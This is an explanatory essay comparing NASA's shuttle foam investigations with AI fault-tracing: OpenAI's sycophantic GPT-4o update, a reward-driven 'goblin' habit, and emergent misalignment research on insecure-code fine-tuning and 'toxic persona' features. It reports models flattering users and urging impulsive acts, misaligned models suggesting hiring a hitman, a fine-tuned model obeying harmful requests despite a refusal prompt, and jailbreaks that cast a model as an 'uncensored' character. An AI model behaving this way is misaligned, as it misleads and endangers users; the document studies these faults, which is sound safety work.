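The shuttle Discovery launched on July 26, 2005, on mission STS-114. After 127 seconds, a piece of foam three feet long and weighing about a pound came off the protuberance air load (PAL) ramp, a long ridge of foam that protected cables and pipes on the tank from the airflow. The piece was more than 25 times heavier than the 0.039-pound limit that NASA's *STS-114 External Tank Tiger Team Report* (2005) gives for that part of the tank. It missed the orbiter. *Timing of fuel tank foam loss saved Discovery from big hit* (Harwood, 2005) reports that engineers thought a strike earlier in the climb, in thicker air, could have been catastrophic. NASA grounded the fleet again.

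The PAL ramp was a known hazard. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers had discussed removing it after the Columbia accident. They instead replaced its front ten feet using a better spraying process, and the foam came off the older part behind. Risk estimates before the flight considered only foam pushed off by trapped air, and only in the first 135 seconds after launch. "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss," shuttle program manager Wayne Hale told a conference later that year, according to *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says*.

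Cameras also showed 15 smaller but significant losses, including one beside the redesigned bipod fitting. That one may have been a side effect of the repair. According to NASA's *External Tank Tiger Team Interim Report* (2005), nitrogen from the air could turn liquid near the cold tank and creep along the new heaters' wiring to the space beneath the foam. As the tank warmed during the climb, the nitrogen would become gas again and push the foam off. Engineers reproduced this process in a laboratory. The repairs also meant more handling, and foam tended to come off where people had worked most. This is only a correlation, but the investigators recommended that workers touch the tank as little as possible.

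Whether the bipod redesign fixed the root cause depends on how one describes the fault. If the fault is foam coming off the bipod ramp, the redesign removed it completely. But that narrow description makes the repair look more complete than it was, because the ramp was only one of several places where the tank shed dangerous pieces of foam. Elsewhere, workers still applied foam by hand, it still had hidden defects, and NASA had no approved way to examine it before a flight without cutting it open.

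In December 2005 NASA chose to leave the PAL ramp off the tank as well, because wind-tunnel tests and computer models suggested that the tank did not need it (*Shuttle foam to be left off fuel tank*, 2005). This removed a second source of foam debris but again left the rest of the foam in place. Engineers who edit a feature face the same choice in how to describe the cause. A feature may account for most of a model's bad answers on the test questions while other mechanisms produce similar answers elsewhere.

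### Where an investigation stops

Three accident theorists offer different ways to organize these facts. The psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is a mistake or violation by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a pilot, and its effects appear almost at once. A latent condition is a weakness that designers or managers created earlier, and it may go unnoticed for years until other events expose it. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens when holes in all the layers line up.

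Columbia had many latent conditions. The wing's requirements were based on the assumption that no debris would strike it, and managers had come to regard foam loss as routine. An active failure at the start of the sequence is harder to find, because the Board found no sign that the workers who applied the foam had been negligent. The decisions not to examine the wing come closest, but they came after the foam had struck. Reason's scheme explains why the shuttle was so vulnerable, even though no one person's slip began the disaster.

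Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, observed that investigators trace causes back until they reach one that offers a familiar explanation and that they know how to fix. Every cause has earlier causes, so the events themselves don't determine where to stop. NASA's foam repairs fit this description closely. NASA's investigators stopped at the broken tiles in 1983, the booster's coating in 1988 and the voids in the foam in 1990, and each time engineers had a repair available. None of these explanations was absurd, but having a repair available is weak evidence that an investigation has gone far enough.

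The Board criticized investigations that stop at identifying the broken part and the person closest to it, so that the part is fixed and the person is retrained or replaced. It traced the causes of the accident back to compromises made decades earlier to get the shuttle approved. But the Board also had to stop somewhere, and it described the kind of safety organization NASA needed without drawing up a detailed plan for one.

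Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, explains accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of events. In her view, a system stays safe as long as designers, managers and operators enforce certain limits on its behavior, which requires accurate feedback. An accident can happen even when every part works as intended, if the parts interact badly or the people in charge do not know what the system is doing.

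For the shuttle, one such limit was the rule against shedding debris, and NASA had poor feedback on whether it was being met. NASA did not recover the tanks after flight. Around 30% of missions had no pictures good enough to show whether foam was missing, and nobody noticed two of the seven ramp losses until the Board asked for a search of old images. The Board also found that no procedure required engineers to update a hazard analysis after something went wrong. In Leveson's view, repairing the ramp without closing these gaps would not restore control, because managers would learn of the next source of debris just as late.

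Still, a cause further back is not always easier to remove for good. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the commission that investigated the accident called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created a headquarters office without this authority, and safety staff at its field centers still depended on the programs they were meant to check for their funding. A congressional audit office complained about this in 1990, and the Board found the same problem in 2003.

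### Is there such a thing as the root cause?

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause altogether. Sidney Dekker argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because what they call the cause depends on where they look and when they stop. Erik Hollnagel writes in *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong* that a "good" cause fits the current norms for explanations, belongs clearly to some known part of the system, and lets people address it at an acceptable cost. Only the first two criteria have much to do with explaining the accident, since the third concerns the investigators' budget.

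Medicine has had a similar dispute, because hospitals borrowed root-cause analysis from industry. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2016) argues that hospitals have adopted the method widely without enough attention to what makes it work in other industries. It criticizes the hunt for a single root cause, weak remedies and poor feedback about whether the remedies helped. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adds that labeling a few factors as causes can distract from how the layers of protection fit together, so some critics would rather call the method "systems analysis". The primer also notes that there is surprisingly little evidence that the method works.

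Patient Safety Solutions' *Forget Brexit* (2016), a reply to Peerally and colleagues, agrees with most of their criticisms of root-cause analysis but still calls it probably the most important learning tool for an organization with a good safety culture. A more basic reply is that even if an accident has fifty causes, someone has to decide what to change before the next launch, and concluding that everything contributed doesn't help an engineer make that decision.

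This reply seems right even if we grant the critics' best point, that no single cause is *the* root cause. An investigator can still compare what each change would prevent. Removing the bipod ramp stops debris from one place. A stronger wing would still let foam fall, but it would protect against foam from anywhere on the tank and against ice. Inspecting the wing in orbit helps only if the crew can then repair it or wait for rescue. A safety office with the power to stop a launch might catch hazards that nobody has thought of, although its benefit is much harder to measure. Hollnagel's point about cost is a good reason to distrust a claim to have found the whole truth, but it is sensible to consider cost when choosing a repair.

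It also explains why the Board asked for several kinds of change. Preventing foam loss would remove a fault, and a tougher heat shield or a repair kit would limit the harm if foam still came off. NASA understood the foam so poorly that relying on prevention alone would have been reckless. The next shuttle flight, STS-114, lost a large piece of foam despite changes to the tank.

### What an AI developer can do that NASA could not

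A language model that has passed its tests for a year is in some ways like a shuttle that has landed safely many times. Its record is useful evidence, but only about the conditions it has met. A developer can also have latent conditions, such as a release date that leaves no time to investigate odd results. And an edit to a model can create a new cause of the fault it was meant to remove, as the heater wiring may have done on the tank.

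The large difference is that AI developers can run far more tests than NASA could. A developer can put thousands of questions to a repaired model in a day, while the whole shuttle program had flown only 113 times in the 22 years before the accident. A ramp lost foam on about one flight in ten, so a few clean flights after a repair would prove very little. If the rate were still 10%, the chance of 29 flights in a row without a loss would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

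A developer can also, in principle, repeat the training with one thing changed. If a model gives harmful advice and researchers suspect one batch of data, they can train a second model without that batch and compare the two. Accident investigators cannot test whether Columbia would have survived under a different schedule. Chance differences in training also affect the result, so researchers may need several runs with the batch and several without it. Repeating the full training of the largest models is very expensive, so researchers often have to use a smaller model or repeat only a late stage of training.

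Training data can also contain redundant causes, like the backup genes in Woodward's example. If either of two batches is enough to produce the fault, the fault would remain after removing just one, and testing each batch this way would wrongly suggest that neither is a cause. Researchers would have to remove both together, and with many possible sources there are soon too many combinations to test.

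Although researchers can retrain a model on different data, they can't rerun the process in which the company's managers chose the data, set the deadline and decided which warnings to ignore. To investigate how those decisions contributed to the model's behavior, they have to rely on documents and interviews, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board did.

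## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT: two faults traced to reward signals

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faults in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update caused the chatbot to flatter its users. Later that year, its newer models began to mention goblins in unrelated answers. The company blamed reward signals in both cases. Its engineers traced the behavior back to training, and neither account describes a feature inside the model.

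### The flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please users sycophancy.

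In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" but compared the second explanation, which followed within days, to a good report on a service outage.

The second explanation concerns the balance between rewards. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weight of each one affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of a user, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

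An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has weight *w* and user feedback has the rest, the total scores are

candid: 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*)

flattering: 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

The candid answer scores higher as long as *w* is above two-thirds. Suppose *w* starts at 0.8 and engineers make two changes that each lower it by 0.1. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 7.1 to 6.9. With both, *w* falls to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher by 7.2 to 6.8, and training begins to reinforce flattery. Each change is a cause, because undoing either one would make the candid answer score higher again, but testing them one at a time would have shown no problem with either.

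### Why the tests missed it

Before a release, OpenAI runs a model on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to it, checks it for serious dangers and tries it out on a small number of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The model did well on the question sets, and the trial users liked it. Some of the staff felt that its behavior was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

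One of the user trial's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on that measure. The trial could therefore confirm that training had raised users' ratings, but it was a poor test of whether those ratings were a good training target.

OpenAI corrected the flattery in two steps. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. This reduced much of the harm within hours without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

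The rollback was a more thorough repair than the new prompt because the old weights had never gone through the update. It removed every way the update had caused flattery, without anyone having to identify them. It also discarded any improvements the update had made, and because it undid all the changes at once, OpenAI could not tell from it which ones had caused the flattery. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". For example, the company had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

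A rollback also leaves the next update exposed to the same fault unless the rewards change. OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to let users choose from several default personalities. Training for Nerdy, one of the personalities it later offered, led to the second fault.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

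After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and their frequency did not look alarming at the time.

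With GPT-5.4 the habit became hard to miss, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen Nerdy. That setting added a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Relative to the number of responses, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

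(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have made the word appear more evenly. But these figures can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. Any model might mention goblins more often when instructed to be nerdy and playful, even if training had never rewarded it for doing so.

OpenAI therefore used Codex, its AI coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal that engineers had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers with those words higher.

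Because the answers were to the same task, the result can't be due to creature words appearing mainly in tasks where scores are high anyway. But it could be due to playfulness. If the reward favors playful answers, and playful answers contain more goblins, then answers with goblins will score higher on average even if the reward doesn't favor goblins themselves. Engineers could test this by replacing the goblin in an answer with an equally playful image and scoring both versions. OpenAI does not mention such a test or say how much higher the answers with creature words scored.

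Training would make goblins more common whether the reward favored the creatures themselves or playfulness, but the right repair depends on which it favored. If it favored the creatures, engineers could correct that preference and keep the playful style, but if it favored playfulness, any reward for the same style could bring back the goblins or produce another habit in their place.

### How the habit spread

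The audit did not explain the one-third of goblin mentions that occurred without the Nerdy prompt, since the Nerdy reward applied only when that prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented figures, if the rate with the prompt rose from 2% to 8%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.08%. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from answers given with the prompt to answers given without it. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training on one kind can affect the other.

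OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning. If a reward favors playful answers and some of them mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often, and more of these answers end up among the examples. The next round of fine-tuning then teaches the habit directly, whether or not the original reward is still in use. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

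How long such a habit survives depends on how strongly the reused answers pass it on. Let *g* be the rate of goblin mentions in one model, *k* the multiple of that rate which the reused answers pass on to the next model, and *s* the amount that the reward adds. In this simplified picture,

next rate = *kg* + *s*

Removing the reward sets *s* to zero. If *k* is 0.5, a rate of 8 mentions per 1,000 answers falls to 4 in the next model and 2 in the one after. If *k* is 1, the rate stays at 8, and if *k* is above 1, the rate keeps growing even without the reward. Filtering the reused answers lowers *k*.

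GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality that started the habit. The creatures in the fine-tuning data are a likely reason, but the Nerdy reward may also have contributed. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, and the company does not say whether that training still included the reward.

### A test on smaller models

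Researchers outside OpenAI have tested how far a goblin habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model answer thousands of varied requests and mention a goblin every time. They then fine-tuned copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on these answers. They trained each copy with only one system prompt and tested it with many others.

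One of the training prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and models trained with it rarely mentioned goblins under other prompts. Averaged over three training prompts, the models mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under the prompt they had trained with and in 0.4% under the others. When models had first gone through goblin training with no system prompt, they mentioned goblins after the same later training in 72.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 68.0% under the others.

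Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the character a model adopts when nobody tells it how to behave. They propose that this persona also influences the model's answers when it plays other characters. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average activations that each prompt produced. The closer these were to the activations with no added prompt, the more widely the habits learned under that prompt tended to spread. Across four habits, including goblins and flattery, the correlation between closeness and spread averaged 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

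They also looked for where in the model the habit acted. While a fine-tuned model read a request, they replaced some of its activations with those of the original model. If the goblin habit appeared only with its training prompt, replacing the activations at that prompt removed much of it. If the habit had spread to other prompts, the replacement worked at the fixed marker that comes before every answer. This locates the process but doesn't identify a feature, though it is more than OpenAI has reported about its own models.

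These experiments suggest that a habit from Nerdy training need not spread by itself, and that reused answers could have spread it. If engineers collected goblin answers and trained on them as ordinary examples, without the Nerdy prompt, they were in effect repeating the training that spread goblins everywhere in the small models. The experiments don't refute OpenAI's account, because they used far smaller models and trained them on examples instead of rewards. OpenAI also saw the two rates rise together during training, so some of the transfer may have been direct.

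Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that OpenAI does not mention. During fine-tuning, they penalized the model when its answers without a system prompt moved away from the original model's. They tried this with the training prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which normally lets goblins spread to other prompts. In Qwen3-4B, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed about as high as before. Such a penalty might have let OpenAI keep a Nerdy personality and confine the goblins to it.

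### What each remedy changed

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. The change removed the prompt that most strongly brought out the habit, but it did not alter the model and could not affect the third of mentions that came from elsewhere.

OpenAI also addressed the upstream causes. It removed the reward signal that favored goblins, which was the original cause, and filtered out training data that contained creature words, which interrupts the feedback loop. Neither change repairs a model that has already been trained. A filter that looks for certain words can also miss the same habit in other words, and careless filtering will remove good examples, such as legitimate mentions of frogs.

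These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's employees tried that model in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once, so the company added an instruction to the developer prompt, the text a developer puts ahead of the user's messages. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported on the instruction, which was in a file OpenAI had published with Codex's code. Willison (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

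OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction against goblins, for users who wanted them back. The command can only bring them back if the habit is still in the weights. Like the withdrawal tests for Alzheimer's drugs, running it removes the treatment and shows whether the underlying problem remains. Arena, a service that lets people compare models, gave GPT-5.5 no such instruction and posted a chart of creature words in its traffic. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, cites the chart as evidence that the habit was real.

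Even where it applies, an instruction may not fully control a tendency learned in training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When they added a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. A similar failure of the goblin instruction would be a minor nuisance, but it would be serious for an instruction against giving dangerous advice.

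The instruction was still a sensible choice for a model that was about to be released. It took almost no time to add, and the fault was mild enough to tolerate. The instruction's side effects were also small, though it might make the model less likely to mention a pigeon even when one would be a good example. But it could not protect the next model, because mentions of goblins could enter the training data again if engineers reused answers that GPT-5.5 had written without the instruction.

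### How strong the evidence is

OpenAI's case against the Nerdy reward is good, but it rests on comparison and timing. A more direct test would be to repeat the training with only the reward removed, but the company reports no such run. It also reports no mediating feature. Other explanations therefore remain possible. For example, if creature words were already common in the fine-tuning data, that could have made them more frequent in the model's answers both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward would then have added to a habit that came from the data. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

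Outsiders had even less evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of questioning several GPT models before OpenAI had published its explanation. Asked for a creature whose name starts with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. It never mentioned a goblin in ten conversations about fantasy and adventure. The post treats this as evidence against a cause in the reward training and leans toward the explanation that coding personas sometimes trigger the goblin mentions.

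The test was too small for that conclusion. If a model mentions goblins in one answer out of a hundred, the chance of seeing none in ten answers is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. OpenAI could find the pattern because it could count words across all of ChatGPT's traffic, and the reward because it had kept the scores from training. An outside investigator with access only to the finished model would have had neither the traffic nor the scores.

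### Why goblins?

OpenAI does not explain why the Nerdy reward favored creatures. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* includes guesses that a few human raters liked goblins and that training exaggerated their taste. Others in the discussion pointed to the language of programmers, who have long blamed gremlins for mysterious faults. An early manual for the Unix operating system describes a gnome that collects the characters a user types. If a model learned from such text that nerdy writing has creatures in it, a reward for nerdy writing would favor creatures without anyone intending it.

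These guesses call for different repairs. If one rater's odd taste was the cause, removing that rater's scores would fix the problem. An association from pre-training would remain after the Nerdy reward was removed, and it could affect the next playful personality OpenAI designs. OpenAI does not say whether people or a model scored the answers, but a scoring model might have the same association.

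OpenAI nevertheless calls the reward the "root cause". As with NASA's investigations of the foam, this is partly a decision about where to stop tracing causes, and the reward was a cause that engineers knew how to remove. OpenAI could have gone further back, to the wording of the Nerdy prompt or the decision to offer personalities at all. It could also have stopped at a later cause, the practice of reusing the model's answers without checking them for habits. Changing that practice may be more useful, because the practice can spread a habit from any reward, while a better Nerdy reward prevents only the faults that come from Nerdy.

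For the same reason, searching for creature words is a narrow safeguard. The essay *The goblins are the paperclips* argues that people noticed this fault only because it showed up as a single noun that anyone could search for. A reward could just as easily change how often a model uses its tools, how it formats its answers or how confident it sounds. The essay suggests that unnoticed changes like these are probably much more common than the ones people notice. It offers no measurements, and such cases would be hard to count. The GPT-4o update gives the argument some support, because flattery has no single word to search for, and that fault passed OpenAI's tests and reached the public.

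## Emergent misalignment: a persona feature and where it came from

OpenAI traced the goblins to a reward signal but published no feature responsible for the habit. For emergent misalignment, researchers know which training examples cause the fault, because they chose them, and they have also identified features in the finished model that control it. They then traced the origin of those features to pre-training, before any fine-tuning.

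### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

In early 2025, researchers reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and several newer ones.

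The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues describe misaligned models suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines and that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

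These models usually still refused explicit requests for help with something harmful, so they had not simply lost their safety training. The researchers also fine-tuned other models to accept such requests, and those models did so without becoming malicious in general.

Another control used the same insecure code, but the user's message asked for code with security flaws, for example for educational purposes. A model trained on these conversations showed no similar misalignment, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters too. An assistant looks malicious if it slips security flaws into a user's program, but not if the user asked for them.

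A newer experiment supports this idea with training data that contain no code or advice. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned and had it continue lists of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a fresh copy on the lists, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. This copy also gave misaligned answers, most often when questions were formatted like the training examples. Copies trained on lists from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost none.

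### Finding the feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers in any one field made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not.

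Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model saw no bad examples and only received higher scores when its answers were incorrect. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes referred to itself as another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

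To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They trained it on activations from the base model, the version that exists after pre-training and before any training as an assistant. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers and computed the average strength of every feature.
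2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers. They also subtracted these ten from the misaligned models. In both directions, they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active, in order to interpret it.

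The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, had the tenth-largest increase. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) prints some of the passages that activate it most. In one, a German airman of the Second World War laughs about firing on a crowd in a market square. In another, a character in a story schemes to trap a man into marriage. In ordinary chats, the feature is most active on jailbreaks (messages that try to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Several of the other nine features are related to sarcasm, and one of these is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

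Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o, which had never gone through the bad fine-tuning, made 57% of its answers misaligned. That is close to the rates for the models trained on incorrect advice, which ranged from 56% to 71%. Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, it almost eliminated the misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

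The feature also leaves part of the behavior unexplained. In a broader set of tests, steering the original model with it produced illegal recommendations but no factual errors. The models trained on incorrect advice made factual errors in 61% to 92% of their answers on the same test, so they must have learned to give false information in some other way. Wang and colleagues found no single feature that reproduced the full pattern of behavior of any fine-tuned model.

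### Why a persona would spread

Wang and colleagues propose that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making the bad training answers more probable, but it also makes the model behave badly everywhere else.

A small calculation makes the proposal concrete. Suppose GPT-4o's answers are a mixture from a helpful character and a malicious one, and *m* is the malicious character's share. Asked for ordinary code, the malicious character writes insecure code half the time and the helpful one 1% of the time. The probability of insecure code is then

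0.5*m* + 0.01(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.01, this is about 1.5%, and if *m* is 0.8, it is about 40%. Every training example contains insecure code, so training can lower the loss a lot by raising *m*, without teaching the model anything new about programming. Because *m* applies to every conversation, raising it also makes the advice about husbands worse.

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code to use in a class. The helpful character supplies it as readily as the malicious one, say half the time. The probability of this answer is 0.5 whatever *m* is, so raising *m* doesn't make it more likely. This would explain why the same code did not cause similar harm in the control experiment. Real models are unlikely to contain just two characters, but the calculation shows how the same training answer can have different effects depending on the question.

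### Features that protect against the fault

Ranking features by how much they increase leaves out those that decrease. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post, examines the 1,000 features that decreased most in the same models. Many of them are related to answering questions or giving advice. The one that decreased most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, is most active on the marker that opens each assistant answer and on web pages that explain things in a tone like ChatGPT's. Zhao and colleagues found that the goblin habit acts at the same kind of marker in much smaller models.

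Adding the assistant feature back brought misalignment below 1% in all of OpenAI's misaligned models, and fewer than 1% of the answers were incoherent. But subtracting assistant features from the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona and related features cause misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

This result makes it hard to say what share of the misalignment passes through a feature. Subtracting the toxic persona nearly eliminates misalignment in some models, and so does restoring the assistant feature, so the two shares could add up to nearly 200%. This could be because the features interact or because steering overshoots. Subtracting a direction at full strength may push a feature well below its original level, and adding one may push it well above, which can suppress bad answers that the feature did not cause.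 These experiments show that a feature can control the behavior, but measuring its share would require returning the feature to the exact level it had before fine-tuning.

### The largest change need not be the cause

Wang and colleagues ranked features by increase to get a shortlist, because steering with each of two million features and grading the answers would take far too much computing. But a feature can change a lot and have little effect on the answer. Suppose one feature rises by 10 units, each of which adds 0.01 to a harmful answer's score, and another rises by 1 unit, which adds 0.5. The first feature ranks higher, although the second contributes five times as much to the score.

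Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank features by their estimated effect instead. They use questions that a misaligned model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each answer, they estimate how much the loss would rise if a feature were at its average level instead of its actual one. Let *a* be the activations at one position in the question, *ā* their average over many texts, *d* the feature's direction, and *g* the gradient, which records how a slight change in each activation would change the loss. The estimate is

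*δ* = −(*g·d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

The first factor measures how much the answer's probability depends on the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is above its average. A feature needs both to get a high score. Dupre la Tour and Mossing then subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one. The method needs only the misaligned model, not an earlier version to compare it with. It assumes that a feature's effect is linear, so it can be wrong where the effect levels off.

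They used 35 pairs of answers to test it on a model that OpenAI had trained to give inaccurate health information. The top 100 features by estimated effect included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

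The same feature ranked first in both models. It is most active on heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative". Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and undue endorsement by 40%. This makes it a single target for two faults, but Woodward's test of specificity counts against targeting it, because political argument is often legitimate and a model without this feature might write it badly.

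### Looking for the origin in web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of text gives a model persona features, and whether that text could cause emergent misalignment by itself. They studied four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice in the same field. Comparing these two copies is better than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because a feature that becomes more active only because the training was about medicine does so in both copies. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation were among those that became more active, while features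 for refusals and for the assistant's identity became less active.

Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to emergent misalignment, and steered with each. Only 25 produced it. Randomly chosen features from the same lists almost never did, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, is most active on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" version of itself. Adding it to an aligned copy of the model made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

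The 62% measures how much misalignment steering with the feature can cause, not how much the feature contributed during fine-tuning. The researchers chose the steering strength that gave the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent ones to at most 10%, whereas fine-tuning strengthens a feature only as far as that helps predict the training examples. In Qwen, steering with the best feature produced only 16% misaligned answers, fewer than fine-tuning did.

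The reverse test, subtracting features from the misaligned copies, gave a different ranking. The features that most strongly caused misalignment in healthy copies of Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably repair the misaligned ones, whose misalignment probably depended mostly on something else. Other edits worked better. In Llama after the medical training, restoring a feature for the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. How much a feature had risen also did not predict how well steering with it worked, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing would expect.

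The companies have not published the four models' pre-training data, so Vetter and colleagues instead traced the features to text in a sample of one million web pages from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average strength and read the top ones. Many of these pages concern fictional villains, domination or coercive control, and some are first-person accounts of abuse. The features for sarcasm and jailbreaks are active on pages across almost all topics that have a mocking tone or discuss how to get around a restriction. Most of the top pages come from blogs, opinion posts and fan sites that describe fictional characters.

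Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. A page can activate a feature strongly without having helped to create it, and nobody knows whether these pages were in the models' training data. To find out whether the feature would still form without such pages, they would have had to pre-train a model without them, which was too expensive.

### Villains alone were not enough

They could still test whether fine-tuning a finished model on the pages would cause the fault. For three features, they selected the 1,000 most suitable pages. One model wrote a user question for each page, and a second removed the web-page clutter but kept the content and tone. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts mostly made the models incoherent. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a copy of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

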